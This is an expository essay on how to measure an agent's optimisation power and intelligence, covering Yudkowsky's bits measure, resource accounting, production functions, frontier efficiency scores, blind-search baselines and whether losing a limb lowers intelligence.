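Resource use can also grow without limit while the result stays the same. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of machinery that collects the energy of a whole star) to power endless checks that the coin is gone. It still scores no more than one bit, because the coin already had an even chance of landing tails.

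Trials in the world are attempts that an agent makes in reality rather than in its head. In the comments on the same post, Tyler listed the usual ways of judging a search method: the cost of a solution, the time taken, the number of trials, and the number of generations, or rounds of trials that must happen in sequence. A plant breeder who tests 1,000 seedlings a year for ten years runs 10,000 trials but only ten generations. Tyler pointed out that an observer can count trials and generations without knowing anything about the unexplored parts of the search space. Measuring optimisation in bits requires that knowledge, because the observer has to know how many of the untried candidates would have been as good.

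Counting trials ranks engineers above natural selection, as Yudkowsky wants, but it leaves out everything that happens between trials. Deep Blue and Kasparov each made one real move per turn, so they come out equal. The count can also be unfair to a sensible choice of method. Another commenter gave the example of simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and tolerates fewer bad ones as it proceeds. It may need millions of trials but hardly any knowledge of the problem, so it suits somebody who can run trials easily but lacks the resources for the mathematics that would reduce their number. The commenter added that choosing a method also uses resources.

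### What an observation is worth

An observer can count everything that reaches an agent's senses or only what the agent learns about the problem it is solving. The choice affects how the two locksmiths compare. The one who listens takes in a lot of sound, while the one who tries each combination learns only whether the door opened, so exhaustive search uses less raw input. But both start with a million possible combinations and end up knowing the right one, so they gain the same 20 or so bits of information about the combination.

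In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on what relevant information can do for a controller, meaning anything that acts on a system and may observe it first. The limit concerns entropy, which measures how uncertain the system's state is. If state x has probability p(x), the entropy H is the sum of p(x) × log2(1 / p(x)) over all states, so a system with 1,024 equally likely states has 10 bits. Let X be the state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the reading on which the controller bases its action. Then

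H(X) − H(X′) ≤ D + I(X; C).

I(X; C) is the information gained, or how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the state. D is the most entropy the controller could remove without sensing, across all possible actions and starting distributions of states.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either press a button that switches it over or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't reduce uncertainty about the lamp's state, so D is 0. Looking gives it one bit of information. If it presses the button only when the lamp is off, the lamp always ends up on, and entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, which is the most the limit allows. If there are ten such lamps and the controller can see only three, it can remove at most 3 bits. A master switch that turned on every lamp regardless of its state would make D equal to 10, and the controller wouldn't need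 to look.

The proof is that once the controller has a particular reading, it takes a particular action, which can remove at most D of the remaining uncertainty. Any further reduction in uncertainty comes from the reading.

Removing entropy is different from optimising, because entropy ignores preferences. An agent that wants ten lamps on but reliably turns them all off has removed 10 bits of entropy and scores 0 bits of optimisation. An agent can also optimise without removing entropy. Suppose a lamp is on only 10% of the time, and an agent that wants it on presses the button without looking. The lamp is now on 90% of the time, but its entropy is still 0.47 bits, because the two probabilities have swapped. A lit lamp scores 3.3 bits against the original baseline, so the average score rises from 0.3 to 3.0 bits.

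In *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* (2023), John Wentworth conjectured that observing N bits allows at most N extra bits of optimisation. He measured optimisation by how far the agent's choice of action determines the outcome, much as engineers measure the capacity of a communication line. A commenter refuted the conjecture with an example in which a random 50-bit password guards a line that can carry a million-bit message. An agent that hasn't seen the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing it, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. Observing the password's 50 bits lets the agent send the whole million.

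A single bit can also make a large difference. Suppose a message gets through only if its last digit matches one hidden digit. An agent that knows the hidden digit can send nearly twice as much as one that doesn't, and the gain in bits grows with the length of the message. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) answers Wentworth's question with "arbitrarily many".

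Observing k bits can multiply an agent's average score by at most 2^k, because an agent that can't see can still guess the observation and act on the guess. If the observation has 2^k equally likely readings, the guess is right once in 2^k times on average. No outcome scores below zero on Yudkowsky's scale, so the guessing agent averages at least 1/2^k of the observing agent's score.

The password example doesn't violate Touchette and Lloyd's limit either. Suppose the line carries random noise until somebody enters the right password. D covers every possible starting spread, including one in which the password is already certain. From that spread, a blind agent could replace all million bits of noise with a fixed message, so D is at least a million bits.

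If every bit an agent sees counts equally, 50 bits of password count the same as 50 bits about the wallpaper. That is a reasonable way to measure what the agent's senses took in, but it is almost useless for measuring how much the agent could do with the information. One participant in the discussion doubted that the password holder was relying on only 50 bits, since a password is useless to someone who doesn't know what it opens. Another argued that flipping a switch between two possible futures contributes only one bit of optimisation, and that most of the optimisation went into narrowing the possible futures to those two beforehand. On that view, much of what an agent appears to achieve should be credited to whoever narrowed the options.

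### Charging for the agent's history

Besides dividing by the resources used, Yudkowsky proposed a second measure in *Optimization*: the amount of "prior cognitive optimization" needed to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. Counting only the ten minutes spent at the safe leaves out the evolution that shaped the locksmith's hearing, the master who taught the trade, and the designer who drew the tools.

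His sentence can be read in two ways. On the first reading, prior optimisation counts in an agent's favour. The agent is intelligent if anyone who wanted to match it with as few resources would first have to do a great deal of thinking. On the second, prior optimisation counts against the agent, which deserves less credit if its makers did most of the work. IBM's years of labour would make Deep Blue more intelligent on the first reading and less intelligent on the second. The wording favours the first reading. The second is closer to ordinary accounting, and the AI researcher François Chollet later built a measure that discounts skill due to built-in knowledge or practice.

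A measure that counts work done in advance, such as the programming of Deep Blue, has to divide that work among the agent's achievements somehow. If it divides the work equally among the games Deep Blue plays, each game's share is very large after one game and tiny after a million. The machine would then become more intelligent by playing more, even though its program had not changed.

Deciding where the history begins is also hard. Yudkowsky suggested comparing the programmers with natural selection, and perhaps including the economy that built their hardware. Will pointed out that two people with the same genes could build very different things if one grew up in the early 1900s and the other today. He said he might put together a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he would probably manage only a litter for carrying someone. Yudkowsky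 agreed, adding that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. Jones asked whether anyone could ever standardise these factors enough to compare a wagon built in 1850 with a car built in 1950, but nobody in the thread responded to the question.

If the history starts at the origin of life, people and beavers have equally long ones, and a program's includes its makers' history as well as its own. If it starts at birth, the observer counts the locksmith's apprenticeship but not the evolution that produced the ears. Yudkowsky's wording avoids part of the problem, since he asks how much prior optimisation the result requires, which needn't include evolution's detours. But finding that minimum would require knowing the most efficient way to design an equally good agent, and nobody knows that for a person or a beaver.

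### Whether "resource" has an independent meaning

A later reader worried that Yudkowsky's definition of an intelligent agent, as one that achieves a lot with few resources, was circular. The natural candidate for a resource is energy, or negentropy, which measures how far something is from complete disorder. But the form of the energy matters, since nobody can use the energy in an atomic nucleus without the equipment to release it. Similarly, a diamond is useless to someone dying of thirst in the desert. The reader therefore suspected that "resource" means whatever agents can use for many purposes in many situations, and could find no way to say which agents except by calling them intelligent. *Quotation of the Day 4597*, by the economics blogger DBx (2024), makes a similar point about a black mixture of molecules that "became a resource only because of human creativity and economic opportunity".

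Any agent of limited ability will be unable to use some sources of energy. This is an objection to a reply the reader considered, that one might count all energy because a sufficiently capable agent could unlock any source of it. If we count computation instead, we need to specify how much of it an agent does, and the reader saw no way to do that except by the size of the box the agent fits into. That measure could imply that black holes are the most intelligent systems.

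The circularity does no harm in comparing the two locksmiths. Both can use hours, tools and hearing, so an observer can count these without first deciding what intelligence is. It becomes a problem when agents differ in what they can use. For example, an engineer can use the oil in a well, but a beaver can't. If the oil counts as a resource for both, the beaver is judged wasteful for ignoring it. If it counts only for the engineer, it is held against her even though her own intelligence made it useful.

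A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed a definition of "resource" that doesn't mention intelligence. Something is a resource if an agent could use it for more than one goal and using it for one goal makes it unavailable for another. Using it therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. *Cost in Economic Theory* illustrates this with a hunter who can kill either two deer or one beaver in a day, so the opportunity cost of a beaver is two deer. If other people will trade him three deer for a beaver, he should hunt beavers even if he only wants deer.

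The commenter concluded that what counts as a resource depends on the agent's goals, and that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals. When an agent is pursuing everything it values, it has nothing else to save resources for. The AI that worries about the coin has no other goal, so although using a star's energy on the coin looks extravagant to everyone else, the AI loses nothing by it.

The first conclusion is right, but it makes agents hard to compare, because a busy agent gives up a great deal to spend an hour on a task that an idle agent could do without giving up anything. The second goes too far. Even an agent with a single goal has to divide a limited stock of energy among different ways of pursuing it, and energy used on one check of the coin can't be used for a better one. An observer can also compare how two such AIs would do with equal stocks. If one reached the same certainty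 with a single telescope, it would have shown more skill than the one that built the Dyson sphere, even though neither cared how much energy it used.

Another reader thought the definition didn't need the word "efficient", because a goal can itself include limiting the resources used. Suppose both locksmiths want the safe open as early as possible, and the baseline is somebody trying combinations in random order at two seconds each. That person would have a 0.03% chance of succeeding within ten minutes and a 91% chance within three weeks. The locksmith who listens now scores 11.7 bits and the one who tries every combination scores 0.14, without a separate penalty for time. If the observer also tests agents on a wide range of problems, some with limits on time or memory, wasteful methods will score lower on the problems with limits.

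This works well when the agent cares about the resources being counted. But Yudkowsky measures optimisation by the agent's own preferences, and an observer who adds a penalty for delay to a patient agent's goals is no longer measuring how well it gets what it wants. Natural selection has no preference for fewer experiments, so unless the measure counts resources separately, it would still get the high score that adding "efficient" to the definition was meant to rule out. An agent that cares about saving resources can also look wasteful to someone who sees only part of what it is doing. One reader remarked that a more intelligent agent may handle several problems together in a way that is inefficient for any one of them but efficient for the whole set. Testing on many problems still involves choosing which resources matter, since a test with many deadlines favours fast agents and one with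 many storage limits favours compact ones.

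## Turning results and resources into a comparison

After scoring two agents' results in bits and listing the resources each used, an observer still has to combine the two measures. Yudkowsky first suggests dividing the bits by the resources, which gives the expected answer for the two locksmiths. The one who listened gets 2 bits a minute, while the one who tried combinations in order gets less than a thousandth of a bit a minute.

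### Dividing bits by resources

Measured in bits per trial, blind random search appears less intelligent the longer it runs. It picks candidates at random and keeps the best one it has found. The best of 1,024 random candidates will usually be somewhere around the top 1/1,024, which is worth about 10 bits. Each further bit requires doubling the number of trials, so reaching 20 bits takes about a million. The ratio falls by a factor of about 500, from roughly 0.01 bits per trial to 0.00002, even though the program is the same.

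Better methods can have the same problem. Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power to look ahead linearly further. He also described a pessimistic view of AI in which returns diminish like this almost everywhere, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get only logarithmically more done than one. If that were true, dividing results by resources would give the group a far lower score than any single copy.

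One reader of Yudkowsky's definition objected that people don't become stupider when they receive more money than they can use well. Another replied that the definition counts only the resources a task needs, so someone who can solve a problem for $5 can still solve it for $5 after being given $1 million. This reply works for a rich person who leaves the extra money unspent, but blind search needs all of its million trials to reach 20 bits.

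Dividing results by resources makes sense when twice the resources bring twice the result. This happens when an agent faces more problems of the same size instead of a harder one. For example, a blind searcher opening a series of safes, each with 1,024 combinations, gets 10 bits for about every 1,024 trials, however many safes there are.

Investing is similar, because twice the money in the same shares brings twice the profit. A commenter on *seq rerun intelligence in economics*, a repost of one of Yudkowsky's articles, divides an investor's final wealth by what the market average would have produced and counts each doubling of that ratio as one bit. An investor who beats the market by 25% a year gains about a third of a bit a year, or 16 bits in fifty years. The commenter concluded that even the best investors extract a trivial amount of information. It is better to treat the figure as a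 minimum, since an investor may know things she can't find a way to bet on. The calculation also stops working once a fund is so large that its own purchases move prices.

Yudkowsky soon gave a counterexample to his own formula in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed, because it used only twice the computing power to hit a target about a trillion times smaller. He admitted that dividing was "not a very good measure" and that he had meant something like "pay attention to resources used".

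A commenter pointed out that the example doesn't say how either mind would do with the other's resources. The first might also reach 80 bits with two trillion operations, in which case there would be no difference between them, or it might be searching blindly, in which case the extra trillion would only bring it to 41. Its result with one trillion operations is consistent with both possibilities.

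### Output as a function of each input

Hanson's alternative was a production function, which gives the output for every combination of inputs. A farm's production function might give the tonnes of wheat for each amount of land, labour and fertiliser. Its partial derivative with respect to fertiliser is the extra wheat from a little more fertiliser on the same land with the same labour. For an agent, the output could be bits and the inputs could be its resources:

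bits = f(time, memory, energy, ...).

Yudkowsky asked whether a partial derivative, which divides a little extra output by a little extra resource, was much less naive than dividing total output by total resources. It isn't if the observer looks at only one slope. Blind search with N trials gets about log2(N) bits, so one more trial adds about 1.44/N bits. This is 0.0014 bits at 1,024 trials and 0.0000014 at a million, so the slope falls even faster than the ratio of the totals. The slope can also be zero for the best performer, such as a locksmith who already knows the combination and gains nothing from an extra hour.

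But a production function contains the whole curve as well as its slopes. An observer who has the curves for both of Yudkowsky's minds can see what each would achieve with one trillion operations and with two. Blind search stays on one curve however long it runs, so the observer would not mistake a longer run for a different method.

Hanson thought the hard part of finding such a function was to group diverse tasks into a few similar kinds, do the same for the inputs, and then decide which inputs or features count as the system's intelligence. Researchers have studied how people's output varies with their IQ, both when other inputs are in a normal range and when they are not. Hanson called even this "pretty hard" and didn't see how to extend it to arbitrary systems and tasks.

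AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his later view that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, a further difficulty is that a production function would have no single input for intelligence. It might instead have hundreds of inputs, one for each tool, and a tool that raised output on one task might not help with another.

Yudkowsky's first objection was that information isn't interchangeable the way wheat is. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. He asked how much resource he would have used if he wrote an essay by drawing on a thousand memories, none of which could replace another. Anyone who wants a total faces this problem, so it counts against dividing results by resources at least as much as it counts against Hanson's proposal. A production function can list the thousand memories separately, although nobody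 would ever have enough essays to estimate each memory's effect.

Economists usually compare unlike things by their market prices. Yudkowsky objected that somebody has to work out those prices, and that a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations. Someone building an AI can't leave the valuing to the market, because the AI, like a hedge fund, has to do it itself. Prices also don't help measure the intelligence of a whole human economy, since a more capable system might value the same resources quite differently.

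He considered whether an observer could instead use the value the agent itself places on each resource. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that an efficient AI should divide each interchangeable resource among its tasks so that moving a unit from one task to another would never help. The expected gain from a unit of each resource would then measure what that resource is worth to the agent. But suppose an agent would rather have two units of processing power than one unit of memory. That could be because memory is worth less than twice as much as processing power to any well-designed agent, or because this agent uses memory badly. The observer couldn't tell which without already knowing how efficient the agent is.

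Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that economists measure tasks they take for granted, while a creative agent may reach its goal without doing those tasks. Suppose an observer rates a planner by how many cars she makes from a given amount of steel, but the planner's aim is to get people working. If she arranges for them to work at home, she makes no cars and scores zero. An AI or an economy might even abolish money, which would remove the observer's unit of account. The observer can avoid this problem by measuring how well the planner achieves her final goal. But the observer then needs to know that goal, which Yudkowsky wanted to infer from the agent's behaviour.

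Hanson answered that even if output was measured in Yudkowsky's bits, simply dividing it by resources still made little sense. He granted that a production function leaves out relevant details, but thought it much closer to reality than simple division. He added that markets help people group and measure inputs, and that Yudkowsky would have even more trouble without that help. This seems right, because dividing by resources requires an exchange rate between hours and gigabytes, so it also faces the problem of valuation.

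The next day, 30 October, Yudkowsky published a follow-up on the place of intelligence in an economy. He described economics as the study of dealings regular enough to repeat, such as turning 3 units of steel and 1 unit of labour into a truck. Choosing the truck's design from an immense number of possible arrangements takes intelligence, and a cleverer design might need less steel. Designing also uses resources, such as time, that can't go to two tasks at once, so economics applies inside the mind as well. He conceded that money, adjusted for inflation, seemed a good stand-in for an economy's preferences, since an economy has no central preference ordering.

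In the truck example, the cleverer design changes the function rather than adding an input, so the same steel and labour produce more trucks. One could therefore define intelligence as whatever explains a difference in output after allowing for all the listed inputs. Economists measure productivity in much this way, and they know that the remainder also includes luck and any inputs they forgot to list. For example, if an observer left hearing off the locksmiths' list, the advantage of better hearing would be counted as intelligence.

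Economists had studied the production of knowledge for decades, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure how far they had gone and asked readers to correct him. *Knowledge and Intelligence as Factors of Production* (2007), a reading list, recommends work by Zvi Griliches on research, education and productivity, by Jack Hirshleifer on the private and social value of information, and by Robert Solow on learning by doing. This work shows that knowledge can appear in a production function, but it concerns human economies, whereas Yudkowsky had asked for a way to compare systems whose goals and internal prices the observer doesn't know.

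By 2013 he was asking for something close to what Hanson had recommended. He wrote that the narrowness of the target an agent hits doesn't correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe. He also proposed that anyone with a view about self-improving AI should write down return-on-investment curves, showing how much more cognitive work comes from more computing power or better algorithms. An experimenter can measure such a curve for a program by running it with different amounts of computing power, but can't vary the size of a person's brain in the same way.

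### Ranking agents without a formula

Yudkowsky wrote in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of agents unranked. On the strictest version, A beats B if A's result is at least as good, A uses no more of any resource, and A does strictly better on the result or at least one resource. An observer can apply this rule without knowing prices or a production function. The rule also gives the right answer for blind search, where a longer run gets a better result but uses more trials, so neither run beats the other.

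If hearing is on the list of resources, the measure also can't rank the two locksmiths, the example that made the definition attractive. The one who listened used less time, but he also used his hearing, which the other did not. Nor can the observer rank engineers against natural selection, because engineers use electricity and workshops and natural selection doesn't.

The observer can fix the problem in the first case by comparing the resources the agents had available instead of the resources they used. Both locksmiths had ears, and given the same tools and ten minutes, one of them opens the safe and the other almost certainly does not.

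In 1957 the economist M. J. Farrell found a way to get numbers out of comparisons like these. He took the most efficient firms in a sample as a frontier and measured how far every other firm fell short of it. Suppose four programs solve the same puzzles equally well:

| Program | Seconds per puzzle | Joules per puzzle | Beaten outright by | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | none | 1 |
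| B | 8 | 2 | none | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | none | 0.83 |
| D | 8 | 8 | A, B and C | 0.63 |

The partial ordering places D last but can't rank A, B and C. Farrell's method shows that C is inefficient. Giving half the puzzles to A and half to B would take an average of 5 seconds and 5 joules per puzzle, which is 5/6 of what C uses, so C scores 5/6. In 1978 Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Edwardo Rhodes developed this method into data envelopment analysis, which handles many inputs and outputs at once and suits organisations such as schools, whose results have no market price. In effect, it gives each program the weights for time and energy that produce its best score. Even with those weights, C's total is higher than that of a mixture of A and B.

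This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about prices, because the observer doesn't have to supply them. The method also gives high scores to specialists. A program that took a year over each puzzle but used only 1 joule would score 1, because nothing in the sample uses less energy. As the list of resources grows, more agents will use the least of some resource. With a long enough list, a person, a supercomputer and natural selection could all score 1.

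The scores also depend on which other programs are in the sample. Adding a program that needed 3 seconds and 3 joules would lower C's score from 0.83 to 0.5, even though C hadn't changed. The mixture of A and B also has to be possible. Seconds and joules average out over many puzzles, but gigabytes of memory don't. If the table's third column showed gigabytes, anyone alternating between A and B would still need a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory.

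### Subtracting what blind search would have achieved

A different repair keeps Yudkowsky's bits and changes what they are compared with. Let s be the share of outcomes at least as good as the agent's. A blind searcher that makes N trials has a chance of about N × s of doing as well, as long as that number is well below one. If the baseline is a blind searcher with the agent's own number of trials, the agent's score is

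log2(1 / (N × s)) = log2(1 / s) − log2(N),

or its bits minus the logarithm of the trials it used. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* describes the general idea of choosing a reference agent as a "measuring stick". Here the reference agent is blind search. Since it needs 1/s trials on average to find something as good, the score is the number of times one would have to halve its trials to get down to the agent's.

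Blind search then scores close to zero at any budget. If the candidates can be ranked without ties, the best of N random draws averages about log2(N) + 0.83 bits when N is large, so subtracting log2(N) leaves about 0.83 bits. A single random draw averages 1.44 bits.

*A universal score for optimizers* (2018) was an attempt to turn Yudkowsky's definition into a usable number. The hope was to be able to say that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. The score doesn't subtract anything for trials. Its listed properties include that a single random choice gets the same score in any setting, and that the best of k random choices may also get roughly the same score in any setting. Subtracting for trials depends on the second property.

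The new score supports Yudkowsky's guess about the two minds. If a blind trial took a single operation, the mind with 40 bits would score 0.1 and the mind with 80 bits would score 39.1. A realistic trial takes many operations, which raises both scores equally, so the gap stays at 39 bits. The method also works with time if the observer counts how many blind trials would fit in the time the agent took. For the locksmiths, this gives 11.7 and 0.14 bits, the same as when speed was part of their goal.

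These results depend on the agent having a single problem and learning only whether it has solved it. Suppose a blind searcher opens two safes with 1,024 combinations each. That takes about 2,048 trials, so its score is 20 − 11 = 9 bits. With ten safes it scores nearly 87 bits, though it is no more skilled. Scoring each safe separately and adding the results brings the total back to zero, but the observer then has to decide where one problem ends and the next begins.

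That can be hard to decide. In the earlier example of the panel of switches, suppose the agent has a counter showing how many are on. It flips the switches one at a time and undoes any flip that lowers the count, so it needs one reading at the start and one for each switch.

| Method and task | Bits | Trials | Bits per trial | Bits minus log2(trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search, easier target | 10 | 1,024 | 0.01 | 0 |
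| Blind search, harder target | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| Switch by switch, 10 switches | 10 | 11 | 0.91 | 6.5 |
| Switch by switch, 1,000 switches | 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.999 | 990 |

Only subtraction gives a steady figure for blind search, and only division gives one for the agent with the counter. Each formula assumes a production function. Division assumes that output grows in proportion to resources, and subtraction assumes that output grows by one bit each time resources double. Hanson's criticism of division therefore applies to the logarithm as well.

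An observer could treat each switch as a separate problem, which would lower the agent's score to around zero. That seems fair if whoever built the panel supplied the counter and told the agent to go switch by switch. But if the agent discovered on its own that the problem could be split up, that discovery was probably the most intelligent thing it did, and the score no longer counts it.

*A universal score for optimizers* presents a similar difficulty as a paradox about repeated games. An agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that much utility. If it picks 8, three of the ten choices are at least as good, so it scores 1.7 bits. If it plays twice and picks 8 both times, 15 of the 100 possible pairs have a total at least as high, so it scores 2.7 bits. After ten rounds of 8 it has 8.5 bits, although it only repeated one decision. A commenter suggested using random programs as the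 baseline instead of random sequences of moves. A short program that picks 9 every time has a fixed chance of being chosen and beats the agent in a game of any length, so the agent's score can't rise without limit.

Even after subtracting trials, the number of bits still depends on how the observer lists the options. If one option in 1,000 is good and she merges 900 of the bad ones into one as trivial variants, finding the good option counts for 6.7 bits instead of 10.

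This method doesn't count resources that blind search has no use for. A program that looks up the right answer in an enormous table needs one trial and gets the full 20 bits, because a blind searcher couldn't have used the same memory to run more trials. The observer can count the table separately, but then she is again comparing two quantities with no way to convert one into the other.

Even the starting figure can be impractical to measure. To score a chess-playing policy, an observer could generate random policies and count how many do at least as well, but if the agent plays well, she almost certainly won't find one. A million failures would let her say with 95% confidence that the agent scores at least 18 bits. To measure higher scores, *A universal score for optimizers* suggests sampling good policies more often and correcting for the bias, which requires access to a better player than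 the one she is measuring.

### Whether "intelligence" names a power

All four methods try to correct for resources. The reader who ranked the third-grade supercomputer above the second-grade telephone, even though the supercomputer had a thousand times the resources, thought correcting for them was a mistake. That reader compared computers with heat engines, in which power and efficiency are different quantities, and took "intelligence" to name a power, with components such as speed, depth and breadth. Another commenter noted that contests between Go programs also reward power, since entrants bring their own hardware, aim to win, and get little extra credit for winning on a weak machine such as an Apple II.

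A later reader defended, on similar grounds, the senior researcher who had wanted to measure an AI by its memory, processing power and bandwidth. The researcher may have had in mind what is now called the scaling hypothesis, the view that AI systems become more capable mainly by using more computing power. On that view, a list of resources helps predict what a system can do, but it still doesn't distinguish a good program from a bad one on the same machine.

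If we divide results by resources, the telephone wins unless the supercomputer achieves a thousand times as much, and it is unclear what that would mean for school grades. Subtracting logarithms penalises the supercomputer much less. A thousandfold difference in resources takes 10 bits off its score, so it comes out ahead if its answers are more than 10 bits harder to hit by chance than the telephone's, which could easily happen on a long test.

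Ordinary usage equates intelligence with power less clearly than the objection suggests. If two pupils solve the same problem and one takes a tenth of the time, people call the quicker one brighter. Because human brains are all roughly the same size, people had little need to distinguish power from efficiency before there were machines of very different sizes.

A comparison at equal budgets can respect both intuitions. The supercomputer as it stands can do more than the telephone, and anyone who wants to call that "more intelligent" can. But if an engineer copied the telephone's program onto the supercomputer and the program reached fifth-grade level there, most people would agree that the telephone had the more intelligent program and that the supercomputer's advantage was its hardware. One reader who sided with Hanson made the general point that adding money or hardware is a straightforward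 way to make an agent more powerful, while getting more out of those resources takes innovation and is what "intelligence" refers to.

The engineer might instead find that the telephone's program cannot use the extra hardware and stays at second-grade level, while the supercomputer's program is too large to run on the telephone. Each program then wins on its own machine, so the result depends on the chosen resource budget. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed counting scalability, the ability to use extra resources, as a dimension of intelligence. That would favour the supercomputer's program if it kept improving on still larger machines. But the commenter also wondered whether a human mind would cope with ten times the memory or be overwhelmed by it, and whether it could run at all on half its computing resources. It seems odd to call a person unintelligent for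 failing both tests, since nothing in her life requires either ability.

Equalising the hardware also has a limit. An engineer can move a program from one computer to another because the program and the machine are separate. But much of what a person knows and how she thinks depends on the connections between her neurons, so giving two people the same brain in order to compare only their methods would remove the difference in methods too.

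## Does losing a limb make an agent less intelligent?

A carpenter who loses an arm is a good test of any measure of intelligence, because her equipment changes in an afternoon while her mind stays as it was. The amputation objection goes like this:

1. A measure based on effects scores an agent by how far it moves the world towards outcomes it prefers.
2. An agent that loses a limb can usually bring about fewer of those outcomes, so its score falls.
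3. Losing a limb does not in itself make an agent less intelligent.
4. A measure of intelligence should not fall when the agent's intelligence stays the same.
5. So a measure based on effects does not measure intelligence.

The argument succeeds against optimisation power, and Yudkowsky can accept that because he introduced optimisation power as a separate quantity from intelligence. It becomes a problem for him if the score still falls after an observer corrects for resources. Most replies are therefore attempts to find a corrected score that makes premise 2 false.

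Premise 3 is also open to dispute. In the comments on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, which put a paper on future AI online for comment by March 2012, one reader wrote that losing both hands would make it harder to solve problems that have nothing to do with hands, because the person could not make notes and would program more slowly. Hands that take part in thinking are a separate problem. The objection that premise 3 supports is clearest when the limb only carries out decisions, as an arm does when it flips a switch.

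The same argument applies in reverse to gaining money. The essay *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* describes a hypothetical in which Bill Gates gives the writer ten billion dollars. The writer can now achieve far more in a wide range of environments, but doubts that anyone would call this a rise in intelligence, and so divides achievement by resources. A reader of Yudkowsky's posts stated the general rule that if the environment changes while the agent stays intact, the agent's wealth may change but its intelligence stays constant. Anyone who accepts this rule and counts the carpenter's arm as part of her environment has accepted premise 3.

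### Machines with no way to act

In 2008, one of Yudkowsky's readers raised the problem for machines, asking whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if there were no human to move its pieces, or if it announced its moves in a form people couldn't readily understand. The reader also asked whether an AI shut in a box is unintelligent until it escapes. The reader thought of intelligence as something inside a mind, and of behaviour as excellent evidence of it but not part of its definition.

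Someone replied by asking how anyone would distinguish the intelligence of Deep Blue from that of "a heavy inert metal box" if Deep Blue had no actuators. (An actuator is any part through which a machine acts, such as a motor or a screen.) Another reader claimed to live near a tree that played excellent chess and lacked only a way to communicate.

Claims about what an agent would do with the right equipment need to be testable, or people could credit trees with any ability. An engineer can test them by connecting the equipment. If she connects a printer to Deep Blue, it will print chess moves, but no output device will get chess moves from a tree. Without a printer, neither one outputs anything, so someone who only watches them can't tell which could play chess.

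### Comparing the agent with random signals

In 2012 a commenter on Altair's attempt to formalise optimisation power proposed a baseline meant to separate it from physical power. The observer asks what would have happened if the agent's output had been random noise. If an AI can affect the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, it can send any of 2^(10^9) signals each second. The observer treats them all as equally likely, and the futures they would lead to make up the baseline. For a person, the observer would use every combination of nerve impulses that the brain could send down the spinal cord.

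These possible outputs make up the agent's option set, which is everything it could send across the boundary the observer draws between the agent and its equipment. The commenter argued that under this measure, paralysed people would not count as less intelligent merely because no signal from their brains will raise an arm. Later in the thread he made the same point about a man in a prison cell, who "isn't less intelligent just because he has less freedom".

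We can test this on the panel of ten switches, each on or off at random. Suppose the agent can see every switch, and its brain sends ten commands at once, one per switch, to flip it or leave it alone. Only one of the 1,024 possible sets of commands leaves every switch on, so an agent that sends it scores 10 bits.

Now the agent loses an arm and can reach only five of the switches. It can still send ten commands, but five of them have no effect. Whatever positions the other five switches are in, 32 of the 1,024 sets of commands now produce the best result the agent can get. That is 1 in 32, so a perfect performance scores 5 bits. The agent's score has halved even though it made no mistakes either time.

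The new baseline corrects for part of the injury. If the observer uses the untouched panel as her baseline, the one-armed agent averages only 3.7 bits, because she also holds it responsible for five switches it can't reach, each of which is off half the time. The new baseline uses random signals from the same body, which can't reach those switches either, so they no longer affect the score. The score still doesn't return to 10 bits, because random signals are now much more likely to achieve the best result by luck.

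A completely paralysed agent scores even lower, at 0 bits, however clever it is, because every set of commands leaves the panel unchanged and so does equally well. The prisoner is limited in the same way. He has both arms, but if his cell puts five switches out of reach, his best score is 5 bits.

The commenter's own formula used utilities instead of bits. It subtracted the average utility over the agent's option set from the utility the agent achieved. Another commenter suggested dividing this difference by the standard deviation of utility over the option set, so that the unit of utility would not matter.

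If each switch is worth one unit, random signals from the two-armed agent leave an average of five switches on, with a standard deviation of 1.58. Turning on all ten is five more than average, which scores 5 / 1.58 = 3.16 standard deviations. With one arm, the agent beats the random average by 2.5 switches and the standard deviation is 1.12, so it scores 2.24. An agent that perfectly controls n switches scores n in bits and the square root of n in standard deviations. Losing the arm therefore lowers the score by 50% in bits and by 29% in standard deviations. The completely paralysed agent's score in standard deviations is undefined, because it is 0 divided by 0.

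Altair disputed the baseline on other grounds. He thought random output was the wrong zero point, because random signals make a car jerk around and hit things, whereas a car with no capability just sits there. Random signals also do more damage when the agent's body is more powerful. The commenter answered that a car directed by zero intelligence would behave like one whose controls somebody was fiddling with blindly. A stupid program that can only print text would print gibberish and leave the world largely as it was. Random signals have large effects only when something else has already built a powerful machine, such as a bulldozer, and connected them to it.

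The commenter has a point about the car, but the score also depends on the body in another way. Suppose all ten switches start on. A two-armed agent that leaves them alone scores 10 bits, because almost any other set of commands would have turned some off, while a one-armed agent that does the same scores 5. An agent that could turn the switches off may need some intelligence to leave them alone, but it is hard to believe that it needs twice as much with two arms as with one.

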